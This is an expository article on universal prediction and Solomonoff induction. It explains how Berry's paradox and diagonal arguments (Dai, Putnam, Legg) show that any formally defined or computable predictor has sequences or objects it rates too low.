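# Berry's paradox and the sequences that defeat any formal universal predictor

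## Predicting a sequence one bit at a time

Universal prediction is the search for a single rule that can learn any pattern from data without being told what kind of pattern to look for. The subject is part of statistics and computer science, and also of philosophy, where it bears on the problem of induction, or what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past. The best-known candidate goes back to 1964, when Ray Solomonoff proposed combining every explanation that a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, made the proposal rigorous around 1970.

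Solomonoff's rule has strong guarantees, but no program can carry it out exactly. According to two related arguments, the problem comes from the goal of universal prediction itself, so it also affects other rules. One argument adapts Berry's paradox, a puzzle about describing a number as indescribable, to find an object to which a given probability distribution assigns far too low a probability. For any predictor, the other constructs a sequence in which every bit is the one the predictor gave the lower probability. Both arguments use the same few definitions.

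### Predictors and measures

In a simple prediction game, a sequence of bits, zeros and ones, appears one bit at a time. Before each bit, a forecaster who has seen all the earlier ones states the probability that it will be a 1. A predictor is a rule that fixes these forecasts in advance by giving a probability for the next bit after every possible finite string of earlier bits. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a philosopher's survey of the field, takes this game as the basic learning problem. Hutter (2007) points out in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that this kind of prediction also covers tasks such as classification, because examples and their labels form a sequence in which the next label must be predicted.

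Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor. After n bits, k of them ones, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. This probability is 1/2 before any data, 2/3 after a single 1, and 4/5 after three ones in a row. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, assuming that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and got a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that it would fail to rise the next day.

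A measure gives probabilities to whole strings. Write μ(x) for the probability that the sequence begins with the string x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions add up to the probability of the string:

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x)

The uniform measure, which describes a fair coin, gives 2^(−n) to every string of length n.

Predictors and measures carry the same information, except when a measure gives some string probability zero. A measure μ predicts a 1 after the string x with conditional probability μ(x1)/μ(x). If μ(x) is zero, this ratio is undefined and the measure gives no forecast after x. A predictor defines a measure by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive bit of a string. For example, Laplace's rule gives the string 111 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, while the fair coin gives it 1/8.

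### Log loss and regret

A single bit cannot show whether a forecast of 70 percent was right, so comparing predictors requires a score summed over many rounds. The standard score here is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 10 bits for 1/1024. It is zero if the predictor was certain of the right bit and infinite if it was certain of the wrong one, and no later success can offset an infinite loss.

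The probabilities a predictor gives to the successive bits of a string x multiply to μ(x), so its cumulative log loss on x is −log μ(x). On 111, Laplace's rule loses 1 bit, then about 0.585, then about 0.415. The total is 2 bits, which is −log(1/4), and 1/4 is the probability the rule gives to the whole string. On a thousand ones, Laplace's rule loses just under 10 bits, while the fair-coin predictor loses 1,000. A predictor therefore does badly on a sequence exactly when its measure gives the opening stretches of that sequence very little probability.

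A predictor's regret against another is its loss minus the other's loss on the same sequence. If their measures are μ₁ and μ₂, the regret of the first against the second on x is log(μ₂(x)/μ₁(x)). Laplace's rule gives the string 010 a probability of 1/12 and the fair coin gives it 1/8, so the regret of Laplace's rule against the coin is about 0.58 bits. On the thousand ones its regret is about −990 bits, so its loss is much lower than the coin's.

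Calibration is a different standard, agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events given 80 percent, about 80 percent happen.

### Mixtures and domination

Suppose a forecaster has a pool of predictors and no idea which one suits the data. A Bayesian mixture uses them all. Give each measure μᵢ in the pool a positive weight wᵢ, with weights that sum to at most 1, and define

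ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

The pool may be infinite, provided that one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The mixture's forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts in the pool. After each bit, every predictor's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to that bit, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. For example, if two predictors have weight 1/2 each, and the first gives a 1 a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.5, the mixture gives it 0.7. The weights then become about 0.64 and 0.36 if the bit is a 1, or 1/6 and 5/6 if it is a 0.

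The property that makes mixtures useful is domination. P dominates Q if there is a constant c above zero such that P(x) is at least c times Q(x) for every string x. A mixture dominates each member of its pool, because no term in the sum is negative and dropping all terms but one can only lower the total. The bound on regret follows by taking logarithms:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x)

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) + log(1/wᵢ)

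The left side of the second line is the mixture's total loss, and −log μᵢ(x) is the total loss of predictor i. The mixture's regret against predictor i is therefore at most log(1/wᵢ), on every sequence and after any number of rounds, with no assumption about where the data come from. If predictor i has a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than 10 bits.

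The bound is strongest when some member of the pool assigns probability 1 to every correct bit. That member has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss over an infinite sequence is at most log(1/w). Each round in which the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least 1 bit to the loss, so there are at most log(1/w) such rounds. Because the total loss is finite, the probability the mixture gives the correct bit also approaches 1.

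The bound on the running total guarantees less against predictors that hedge. Sterkenburg notes that even when some member's forecasts converge to the correct bits of a sequence, the mixture's forecasts may not. The bound allows an occasional bad forecast, as long as the mixture makes up the difference in other rounds.

### What a program can compute

All of this works for any countable pool. For a pool meant to contain "everything", the theory sets the limit at what is computable. Computability is defined using the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory. A universal machine can run any program written for any other Turing machine. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most researchers accept, a Turing machine can carry out any fixed procedure that a person could follow.

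Not everything that a program can approach is something it can compute, and the differences matter throughout this subject.

| Level | What a program can deliver |
|---|---|
| Computable | It always halts with the answer. If the answer is a real number, it halts with an approximation as precise as the user likes. |
| Semi-computable | It produces estimates that never fall and that approach the value from below, with no bound on the remaining error. |
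| Limit-computable | It produces estimates that eventually settle on the value but may rise and fall on the way. |

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare a limit-computable program to an anytime algorithm. A user can stop the program at any time and take its current estimate, which will be close if the program has run long enough, but the user does not know how long that is.

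A halting oracle is an imagined device that determines whether any given program halts, which no program can do. A machine with such an oracle could compute every limit-computable quantity, since it could check at any stage whether the estimates of that quantity will ever again change by more than some small amount. Leike and Hutter describe limit-computability as the highest level that an ordinary machine can approach, and everything above it needs some kind of oracle.

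The theory also takes a measure of simplicity from programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random number has to contain its digits. The choice of programming language affects K(x) by at most an additive constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. That constant does not depend on x, though it can be large enough to matter for short strings.

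We can find upper limits on K(x) by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one so far that has produced x. These limits never increase, but there is no general way to tell when the last improvement has happened. By the usual convention, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the quantities 2^(−K) sum to at most 1 and can serve as the weights of a mixture.

### The universal prior

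There are only countably many programs, and therefore countably many computable measures, so a mixture over all of them exists. Solomonoff considered this mixture and knew it was not computable. It is not even semi-computable in any obvious way, because no program can list exactly the computable measures, which would require determining which programs always halt.

Levin's remedy was to include semimeasures, which are like measures except that the probabilities of a string's two extensions may add up to less than the string's own probability. Suppose a machine reads random coin flips and writes bits, and the probability that its output begins with x is 1/2. If in a quarter of those cases the machine loops forever after x and writes nothing more, the probabilities of the two extensions add up to only 3/8. The missing 1/8 is the probability that the output stops at x. Machines of this type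 define exactly the semi-computable semimeasures, and a program can list the machines.

The universal prior, M, is the mixture over this wider pool, with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)) for each semimeasure ν:

M(x) = sum over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

M can also be defined without a pool. If a universal machine is fed fair coin flips, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. A program p that makes the machine write x comes up by chance with probability 2^(−length of p), so short programs contribute most. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor, which usually doesn't matter in the theory. Different universal machines give different versions of M, each of which dominates the others.

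M dominates every computable measure μ by the argument for mixtures, and its regret against μ's predictor is at most K(μ) bits plus a constant. If a 500-bit program can compute a forecasting rule, M's regret against that rule will never be much more than 500 bits.

M is semi-computable, because running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length of p) whenever a program p writes x gives estimates that rise towards M(x). The forecast probability of a 1 after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and since the estimates of both numbers keep rising, the estimated ratio can move either way. Leike and Hutter proved that the forecasts are limit-computable but not semi-computable, so no other method avoids this problem. Solomonoff also described a normalised version of M, which rescales the probabilities of x0 and x1 at each step so that they sum to the probability of x, while keeping the ratio of M(x1)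 to M(x0) the same. The result is a true measure that still dominates every computable measure, but its probabilities for whole strings, unlike M's, are only limit-computable.

The main theorem about M is that if the data come from a computable measure μ, then with probability one the difference between M's forecasts and the true conditional probabilities under μ goes to zero. For a coin that lands on 1 seven times in ten, M's forecasts approach 0.7. Convergence can fail on freak sequences, such as that coin landing on 0 for ever, but together these have probability zero. The theorem does not require the bits to be independent or the source to stay the same over time. A computable sequence is a special case, because the measure that puts all its probability on that sequence is computable. M's probability for the correct next bit then goes to 1.

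Solomonoff proved a first version of this result 14 years after his original paper, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. He also showed that the expected squared error, summed over the whole infinite sequence, is at most of the order of K(μ), so M makes few large errors when the source is simple. The bound barely restricts when those errors occur. For example, a short program can write a million zeros and then only ones. M will give the correct bit a very low probability at the switch, which the theorem allows because this error counts towards the same finite total.

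### Reliable or optimal

Sterkenburg distinguishes two meanings of "universal." One is universal reliability, which means that a predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable measure. This class of sources is very wide and covers all computable patterns, but restricting the data to it is still an assumption about the world. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the computational limits of statisticians.

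A predictor is universally optimal if it never does much worse than any available predictor, meaning that its regret against each one stays below some constant on every sequence. This definition restricts the competitors but not the data. Hans Reichenbach similarly defended induction by arguing that it need not always succeed, only whenever some method would. Consider the sequence whose nth bit records whether the nth program halts. No program can produce this sequence, and a reliable predictor is not guaranteed to predict it well. An optimal predictor may also do poorly on it, but no available competitor can do better by more than a fixed number of bits.

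M is reliable in the first sense, and it is optimal in the second if the available predictors are the computable ones. But M is not computable, and in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument to show that no computable predictor can do what M does.

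## Berry's paradox and the object a distribution rates too low

Putnam's result covers only computable predictors, so it doesn't apply to M. In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed an argument meant to cover any probability distribution that someone can define, including M. He modelled it on Berry's paradox, a puzzle about naming numbers from about a century earlier.

### The least integer without a short name

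Bertrand Russell published Berry's paradox in 1908 and credited it to G. G. Berry, who worked at the Bodleian Library in Oxford. Russell and Alfred North Whitehead printed it again in *The Theory of Logical Types*, a chapter of their *Principia Mathematica*. Only finitely many English names have fewer than nineteen syllables, but there are infinitely many integers. Some integers therefore have no name that short, and one of these is the smallest. Whitehead and Russell call it "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" and give its value as 111,777. But that phrase has only eighteen syllables, so if it counts as a name, it contradicts the claim that the number has no name that short.

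In the bulletin of the Bertrand Russell Society (2025), Landon Elkind checked the figure of 111,777. "One hundred and eleven thousand" has nine syllables, "seven hundred and seventy-seven" has ten, and no smaller number reaches nineteen. If people leave out the two "ands" when reading it aloud, 111,777 has only seventeen syllables, and the least integer that needs nineteen is 177,777.

In Elkind's count, "name" means the ordinary spoken numeral, so the eighteen-syllable phrase is not a name and there is no contradiction. The paradox arises only if descriptions also count as names. But then nobody can list the short names and look for the first integer that none of them names, because Berry's phrase would itself be on the list, and what it names depends on the rest of the list.

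Whitehead and Russell solve the paradox by sorting names into orders. Elementary names are labels that describe nothing. First-order names pick something out by describing it, second-order names may refer to the whole collection of first-order names, and so on. "Nameable" then has no meaning until someone specifies an order, and any name containing the words "nameable by names of order n" belongs to an order higher than n. Berry's phrase can therefore name a number that has no short name of a lower order, and the contradiction disappears. Whitehead and Russell treat "definable" the same way, since they regard it as nearly the same notion.

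Their chapter also covers Jules Richard's paradox about the decimals that can be defined in a finite number of words. Given a list of all these decimals, we can form a new one whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth decimal on the list. The new decimal cannot be on the list, yet these instructions define it in a finite number of words. Dai's argument resembles Berry's paradox, and the diagonal sequence resembles Richard's.

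### Programs in place of names

Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, removes the vagueness in a different way in *The Berry Paradox*, the text of a 1993 lecture. He points out that it is unclear what it means to specify a number in English words, so he uses computer programs instead. The number's Kolmogorov complexity then replaces the syllable count of its shortest name.

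Berry's number can now be defined precisely. For each n, let B(n) be the least positive integer that no program of n bits or fewer outputs, or equivalently the least k for which K(k) > n. Such an integer always exists because only finitely many programs are that short.

To recover the contradiction, suppose some program could compute K. Another program could then find B(n) by computing the complexity of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and printing the first integer whose complexity is above n. This second program would consist of the program for K, instructions for the search, and the number n. Bédard (2025) calculates in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that the first two parts have a fixed length and that n takes about 2 log n + 1 bits in a code that lets the machine recognise where it ends.

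Suppose the fixed parts take 1,000 bits, and let n be 2,000. Writing n takes 21 bits, so the whole program has 1,021 bits. It would output B(2,000), which by definition no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can output. This contradiction shows that no program computes K.

B(2,000) is a definite number whose definition fits on one line, but every program that outputs it is more than 2,000 bits long. This is no longer a paradox, because a definition need not be a program. Nobody can carry out the definition mechanically, since that would require computing K.

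Partial knowledge of K is limited for the same reason. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) includes a theorem of Kolmogorov's that no computable function can grow without limit while staying below K everywhere. If one did, the search could use it in place of K, and the same contradiction would follow.

Chaitin extends the argument from computation to proof. His program searches the proofs in a formal system, in order of length, until it finds one showing that a particular integer requires a program of at least N bits, and then prints that integer. The program needs about log N bits to record N and a fixed number to check proofs, so for large N it is much shorter than N bits. If the system proves only truths, it cannot contain such a proof for any large N, even though all but finitely many integers require a program of at least N bits.

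### The argument from a short description

*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) replies to Abram Demski, a fellow mailing list member. Demski had objected that Solomonoff's distribution assumes a computable universe, and that a universal distribution should allow for an uncomputable one, however unlikely. Dai agreed, and had spent some time looking for such a distribution before he found an argument that seemed to rule it out.

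The argument concerns distributions over separate objects, such as the positive integers, rather than over the bits of a sequence. A distribution P gives the integers probabilities that sum to at most 1. Any sequence predictor implies such a distribution. For example, it implies a probability that the first 0 will appear in position 1, in position 2, and so on.

Dai sets a threshold of 1/3^^^3, using a notation for very large numbers invented by Donald Knuth. One arrow, written here as ^, means ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stand for repeated exponentiation:

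3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A tower of only four threes is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let x be the least integer for which P(x) is below 1/3^^^3. Some integer must qualify, because the probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 3^^^3 integers can have a probability of 1/3^^^3 or higher.
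2. x has a short description, namely "the least integer to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3", together with the definition of P.
3. A universal distribution should not give such a low probability to anything with a short description.
4. P does give x such a low probability, so P is not universal.

The third step comes from Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. In the universal prior, an object with an n-bit program gets a probability of at least about 2^(−n). If the same rule applied to descriptions, a million-bit description of x would give it a probability of at least about 2^(−1,000,000), which is far larger than 1/3^^^3.

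The description of x includes the definition of P, so x may not be simple if P is complicated. A commenter made this point in reply to Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later post that restates the argument. The extreme threshold mostly answers this objection, because P could escape the argument only if its definition were longer than anyone could write down. But Dai's wording is too broad, because it allows P to be any distribution. The argument applies only to distributions that someone could specify, and most distributions have no finite definition.

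### Whether x is well defined

Demski first responded that x might be ill-defined. He had in mind Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages, in which each language can define truth only for the languages below it, and he thought the definition of x referred to every level at once. Dai replied that x is well defined whenever P is, and that it belongs at most one level above P.

Dai's reply seems right for any particular P. If P(k) is 2^(−k), for example, x is the first integer above the base-2 logarithm of 3^^^3. Nobody could write it out, but it is well defined. The definition of x refers only to P, much as one of Whitehead and Russell's higher-order names refers only to names of lower orders.

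A paradox could return if someone tried to discuss all well-defined distributions at once, including the universal distribution. Demski said he meant this case. Dai answered that any particular distribution someone proposes would still be easy to defeat, and Demski agreed. Demski expected any real solution to the older paradoxes to apply to this one too. He also thought a solution might leave Dai's conclusion in place and explain why it is acceptable.

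### Whether a description must be a program

Another commenter on the later post objected that Solomonoff induction would not treat the phrase as a description of x, because nobody can use the phrase to compute x. In Solomonoff's theory, only a program that outputs x counts as a description of x.

This objection fails if P is computable. A program can then go through the integers, approximate each one's probability, and stop when it finds a probability below a set threshold. It cannot always tell whether a probability exactly equals the threshold, so it may stop at an integer whose probability is slightly too high, but this makes no practical difference. The integer it finds has a short program, yet P gives it a probability that is absurdly low by Solomonoff's own standard.

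If P is not computable, x may have a short definition but no short program. Dai accepted the commenter's account of Solomonoff induction, but replied that a correct version of Occam's razor should give x a probability above 1/3^^^3 because it has a short description, whether or not anyone can compute x from it. When asked why, he asked how we can be so sure that there is no uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find x and show it to us. Assigning x a probability of 1/3^^^3 would mean ruling this out with far more confidence than anyone could justify.

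Dai (2005) had already told a story to the same effect in a mailing-list post, *is induction unformalizable?* Aliens offer to sell sealed boxes that they claim are halting oracles. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no fault, and many people are ready to buy. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud reasons with a universal distribution, so it gives the aliens' claim zero probability and attributes all the correct answers to chance. Dai takes this to show that the universal distribution does not fully capture what people mean by induction, since enough evidence would persuade people that the claim was true.

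One commenter replied that such a device would refute the Church–Turing thesis, so we should redefine "computable" to include whatever the device can output. Dai holds that any formal version of induction would have a similar problem. A distribution based on the new definition would have its own smallest x that is improbable enough, which the new devices could not find.

The disagreement is about the third step of the argument. Someone who thinks only programs should count as descriptions can reject that step when P is uncomputable. Dai supports the step with an intuition about what a reasonable person would believe, which is weaker than a proof.

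### A version that does not depend on description length

Demski also questioned whether description length alone should determine probability. He asked Dai whether the paradox could be derived just from the requirement that a universal distribution dominate the others.

The first version produces only one x, so it cannot show that domination fails. Domination allows any constant factor, even one larger than 3^^^3. Showing that no constant works requires infinitely many objects, which P rates too low by factors that grow without bound.

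Dai's second version provides one. For each n, let xₙ be the least object for which P(xₙ) is below 1/3^^^n. Then define a rival distribution P′:

P′(xₙ) = 1/3^n for each n

P′(x) = c × P(x) for every other x

The probabilities 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on add up to 1/2, and c is the number that makes the total 1. (If the same object is xₙ for several values of n, the smallest such n can set its probability.) At xₙ, P′ exceeds P by a factor of more than 3^^^n/3^n, which grows without bound as n increases, so P does not dominate P′. This argument does not assume that simple objects deserve high probabilities.

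The construction is easier to follow if we replace Dai's thresholds with the smaller values 2^(−2^n), or 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Let P(k) = 2^(−k), the probability that the first 0 in a series of fair coin flips comes on flip k. P(k) first falls below 2^(−2^n) at k = 2^n + 1, so xₙ = 2^n + 1.

| n | xₙ | P(xₙ) | P′(xₙ) | P′(xₙ)/P(xₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/9 | 3.6 |
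| 3 | 9 | 1/512 | 1/27 | 19 |
| 4 | 17 | 1/131,072 | 1/81 | 1,618 |
| 5 | 33 | 1/8,589,934,592 | 1/243 | about 35 million |

For every other integer, P′ is about 0.594 times P. The next ratio, at the integer 65, is about 5 × 10^16.

If the first 0 comes on flip 33, the fair-coin predictor's log loss by then is 33 bits, while that of a predictor based on P′ is about 7.9. If it comes on flip 65, the losses are 65 bits and about 9.5. The fair coin's regret has no upper limit, whereas P′ loses only about 0.75 bits more than P on the integers outside the series. For any P whose probabilities add up to 1, c is at least 1/2, so P′ loses at most 1 bit more than P on any object, and its advantage on the series grows without limit.

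In this example, P′ is as easy to compute as P. More generally, if a computable P gives every integer a positive probability, a program for P can be turned into a program for a suitable P′, with the same allowance for ties as before. If P gives some integer probability zero, it fails to dominate any distribution that gives that integer a positive probability. So no computable distribution over the integers dominates all the computable ones. For computable distributions, the second version is therefore a proof, and it does not depend on which descriptions ought to count.

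Hutter notes in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* that the universal prior dominates every semi-computable semimeasure, which includes every computable rival. If P is the universal prior, it fails to dominate the P′ that Dai's recipe produces, so P′ cannot be semi-computable, meaning that no program can approximate it from below. Dai places P′ at most one level above P in Tarski's hierarchy. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky held that only computable rivals matter.

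### Berry's number and the universal prior

Applied to the universal prior, Dai's recipe produces Berry's number. The universal prior has a version for integers, usually written m, in which the machine fed with coin flips has to output x and then halt. Many programs may output the same integer, but the shortest of them accounts for most of its probability, up to a constant factor. This is Levin's Coding Theorem, which Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* states as a pair of inequalities:

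−log m(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log m(x) + constant

Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, defines m(x) more directly, as 2^(−K(x)). Then m(x) is below 2^(−n) exactly when K(x) is greater than n, so the least integer with a probability below 2^(−n) is B(n), the least integer that no program of n bits or fewer outputs. With the coin-flip definition, the least integer with a probability below 2^(−n) lies between B(n) and B(n + c), where c is the constant in the Coding Theorem.

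B(n) is at most 2^n + 1, because at most 2^n valid programs have n bits or fewer. It can't be much smaller than that, because a program can always produce a number by listing its binary digits. According to Gács, such a program for a number with d binary digits takes about d + 2 log d bits, plus a constant. If that constant is small, B(1,000) has close to a thousand binary digits, and no program for it is much shorter than the list of digits. The universal prior gives it a probability of about 2^(−1,000), roughly the chance of guessing a thousand coin flips correctly. Dai thinks it should have a higher probability because its definition fits on one line.

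Chaitin's theorem also limits what anyone could learn from the device Dai imagined. Suppose the device printed a number and its owner claimed that it was B(n) for some very large n. A proof of the claim would have to show that no program of n bits or fewer outputs that number, and for large enough n a sound formal system contains no such proof. The only reason to believe the claim would be the device's record on questions that people could check.

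## The sequence that does the opposite of what a predictor expects

Dai's argument goes through the integers in order until it reaches one that a distribution gives too low a probability. No search is needed against a predictor of bits. At each step, its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. A program that outputs that bit each time produces a sequence on which the predictor never does better than a coin toss.

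### Building the sequence

The program repeats three steps:

1. Give the predictor all the bits so far (none at the start) and ask for its probability that the next bit is a 1.
2. Output a 1 if this probability is below 1/2, and a 0 otherwise. A tie therefore gives a 0.
3. Add the new bit to the string and return to step 1.

The result is the predictor's diagonal sequence. Suppose a predictor gives 0 and 1 equal probability at the first step, and afterwards gives a repeat of the last bit a probability of 0.9. The first step is a tie, so the sequence begins with 0. The predictor then gives another 0 a probability of 0.9, so the second bit is 1. By the same reasoning the third is 0, and the sequence continues as 0101010101… without end. The predictor gives the first ten bits a probability of 0.5 × 0.1^9, or 5 × 10^(−10), while a fair coin gives them about 10^(−3).

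Two predictors from earlier also have simple diagonal sequences:

| Predictor | First ten bits of its diagonal sequence | Probability it gives them | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for a repeat of the last bit | 0101010101 | 5 × 10^(−10) | 30.9 bits |
| Laplace's rule | 0101010101 | 1/2,772 | 11.4 bits |
| Fair coin | 0000000000 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |

Laplace's rule has the same diagonal sequence as the first predictor but a much smaller loss on it. The rule only counts zeros and ones, so it never detects that they alternate, and its forecasts settle near 1/2. Its total loss over the first 1,000 terms is about 1,005 bits, compared with about 3,320 for the first predictor.

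Every predictor loses at least 1 bit per round on its own diagonal sequence. Each new bit cuts the probability it assigns to the string by at least half, so the first n bits get a probability of at most 2^(−n). If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, because the program above produces it. A rival predictor can then run that program and give probability 1 to each bit it outputs, so its loss is zero. The original predictor therefore has unbounded regret against a computable rival and never converges on the sequence, as Sterkenburg notes, so it is neither universally optimal nor universally reliable.

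As in the Berry search, a program cannot always determine whether a probability is exactly at the threshold, but the computer scientist Shane Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a good estimate is enough. The predictor may then assign some of the bits a probability slightly above 1/2. If the estimates become precise quickly enough, this saves the predictor less than 1 bit over the infinite sequence.

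Adding the pattern that defeated a predictor produces a new predictor with a diagonal sequence of its own. Suppose a mixture gives half its weight to the first predictor and half to one that assigns probability 0.9 to a change of bit. The mixture soon learns 0101…, but it has its own diagonal sequence, in which 0010 repeats forever. The same thing happens if we add a predictor for that pattern.

The name "diagonal" comes from a proof method Georg Cantor published in 1891. Turing used it in 1936 to show that no program can list all the computable sequences. If one could, another program could compute a sequence missing from the list by reversing the nth bit of the nth sequence for every n, as in Richard's paradox. In a table with one sequence per row, the reversed bits lie along the diagonal.

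In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) traces the argument against predictors back to this proof. If a program could list all the computable measures, it could compute a mixture of them with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. That mixture would learn every computable sequence, including its own diagonal sequence, which is impossible.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Putnam published his argument in a volume of essays about Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist who wanted to extend logic from proof to evidence. Carnap's inductive logic would give every hypothesis a degree of confirmation, the probability that a rational person should assign to it on the available evidence. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963, reprinted 1979), Putnam argued that Carnap should abandon this project because no definition of degree of confirmation could be adequate, or match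 what a reasonably good judge of evidence might achieve without one.

Putnam considered objects in a fixed order, each of which either has some property or lacks it, so that a record of them is a sequence of bits. In the simplified form that later writers often use, he set two conditions:

1. If the objects follow a computable pattern, the probability that the next one fits the pattern should eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there.
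2. The probabilities should be computable.

Putnam justified the first condition by arguing that the inductive methods people already use would eventually find any such pattern, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must too. One of his examples was the hypothesis that red objects occupy the prime-numbered positions. The second condition excludes functions that nobody could use even with unlimited time.

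No predictor can meet both conditions. If a predictor is computable, its diagonal sequence is also computable, yet the predictor never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the sequence's next bit. In a talk for Radio Free Europe, Putnam presented this as an argument that a "cleverest possible" learning machine cannot exist.

Putnam's original second condition was weaker. It required only that, given any data, someone could calculate how many further 1s would be enough to raise the probability of another 1 above 1/2. His sequence starts with a run of 1s long enough to do this, followed by a 0, then another long enough run and another 0, and so on. If a predictor meets the first condition, a long enough run always exists, because "only 1s from here on" is a computable pattern. Each 0 comes when the predictor gives it a probability below 1/2. This happens infinitely often, so the predictor fails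 the first condition.

If the program always found the shortest run that works, it would produce the same sequence as the simple construction, except that ties would go to 1. But it may use a longer run, so the predictor is guaranteed to err only at the zeros. In return, the argument also covers predictors whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

Carnap accepted the proof and gave up the first condition. Sterkenburg reports in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Carnap thought no physicist would take a law about prime-numbered positions seriously. Carnap wanted to consider only "laws of finite span", in which the probability of each bit depends on a fixed number of bits immediately before it. The sequence 0101… follows such a law, but the prime-number pattern does not.

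Carnap's reply is consistent, but in it he accepts a limitation. A computable predictor that learned every deterministic law of finite span would still have a diagonal sequence, which would follow a computable pattern outside Carnap's class. Putnam held that existing methods could establish even the prime-number law, so a reconstruction that left it out would be inadequate.

Putnam also claimed that the hypothetico-deductive method meets both conditions. Under this method, scientists add hypotheses to a list over time and predict with the first one that still fits the data. If they ever add the true computable hypothesis, they will eventually adopt it and keep it.

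Kevin Kelly and colleagues criticised this claim in 1994 because it takes the supply of hypotheses for granted. No program can list all the computable hypotheses, so a supply that includes them all is uncomputable. If a program generates the hypotheses, that program and the selection rule together form a single computable predictor, which has a diagonal sequence, as every computable predictor does. Kelly and colleagues asked why Carnap's methods should not have the same outside help.

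Sterkenburg agrees that Putnam's argument counts against every fixed method, not just Carnap's. This includes methods that review their own record and invent new hypotheses, because the instructions for doing so are part of the method. He thinks the argument leaves two possibilities, both of which sound doubtful. Either there are computable patterns that science cannot discover, or science is itself uncomputable.

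### Strong predictors have to be complex

Putnam's argument leaves open whether a simple predictor could learn every pattern of moderate complexity. Legg proved that no simple predictor can. He studied predictors that name the next bit instead of giving probabilities, and he counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. He put no limit on time, memory or data. Here, the complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

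Some simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by nothing but zeros. But every computable predictor p is also wrong at every step of a sequence that is hardly more complex than p itself. The program for the diagonal sequence consists of p and some fixed instructions for reversing its output, so

K(diagonal sequence) ≤ K(p) + c

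where c is the same for every predictor.

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity n or less must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. It cannot learn its own diagonal sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n, and K(p) can be at most c bits lower than the sequence's complexity. If c is 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits must itself have a complexity of more than 9,900 bits.

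Legg also showed that predictors of about this size exist. His example stores the number h of programs with n bits or fewer that print an infinite sequence. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs with n bits or fewer in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the data. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1 bits, and all those that still match the data print the same next bit.

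For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits. No general procedure can find h, because that would require knowing which programs print forever. Legg's proof therefore shows that such a predictor exists but does not give a way to build it.

Some individual sequences also require complex predictors. Suppose a master predictor always copies whichever valid predictor shorter than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far. Its diagonal sequence does the opposite of what the master predicts, so the copied predictor is wrong at every step, and in the long run every predictor shorter than n bits makes infinitely many mistakes. None of them can learn this sequence, although the sequence's complexity is only slightly more than n.

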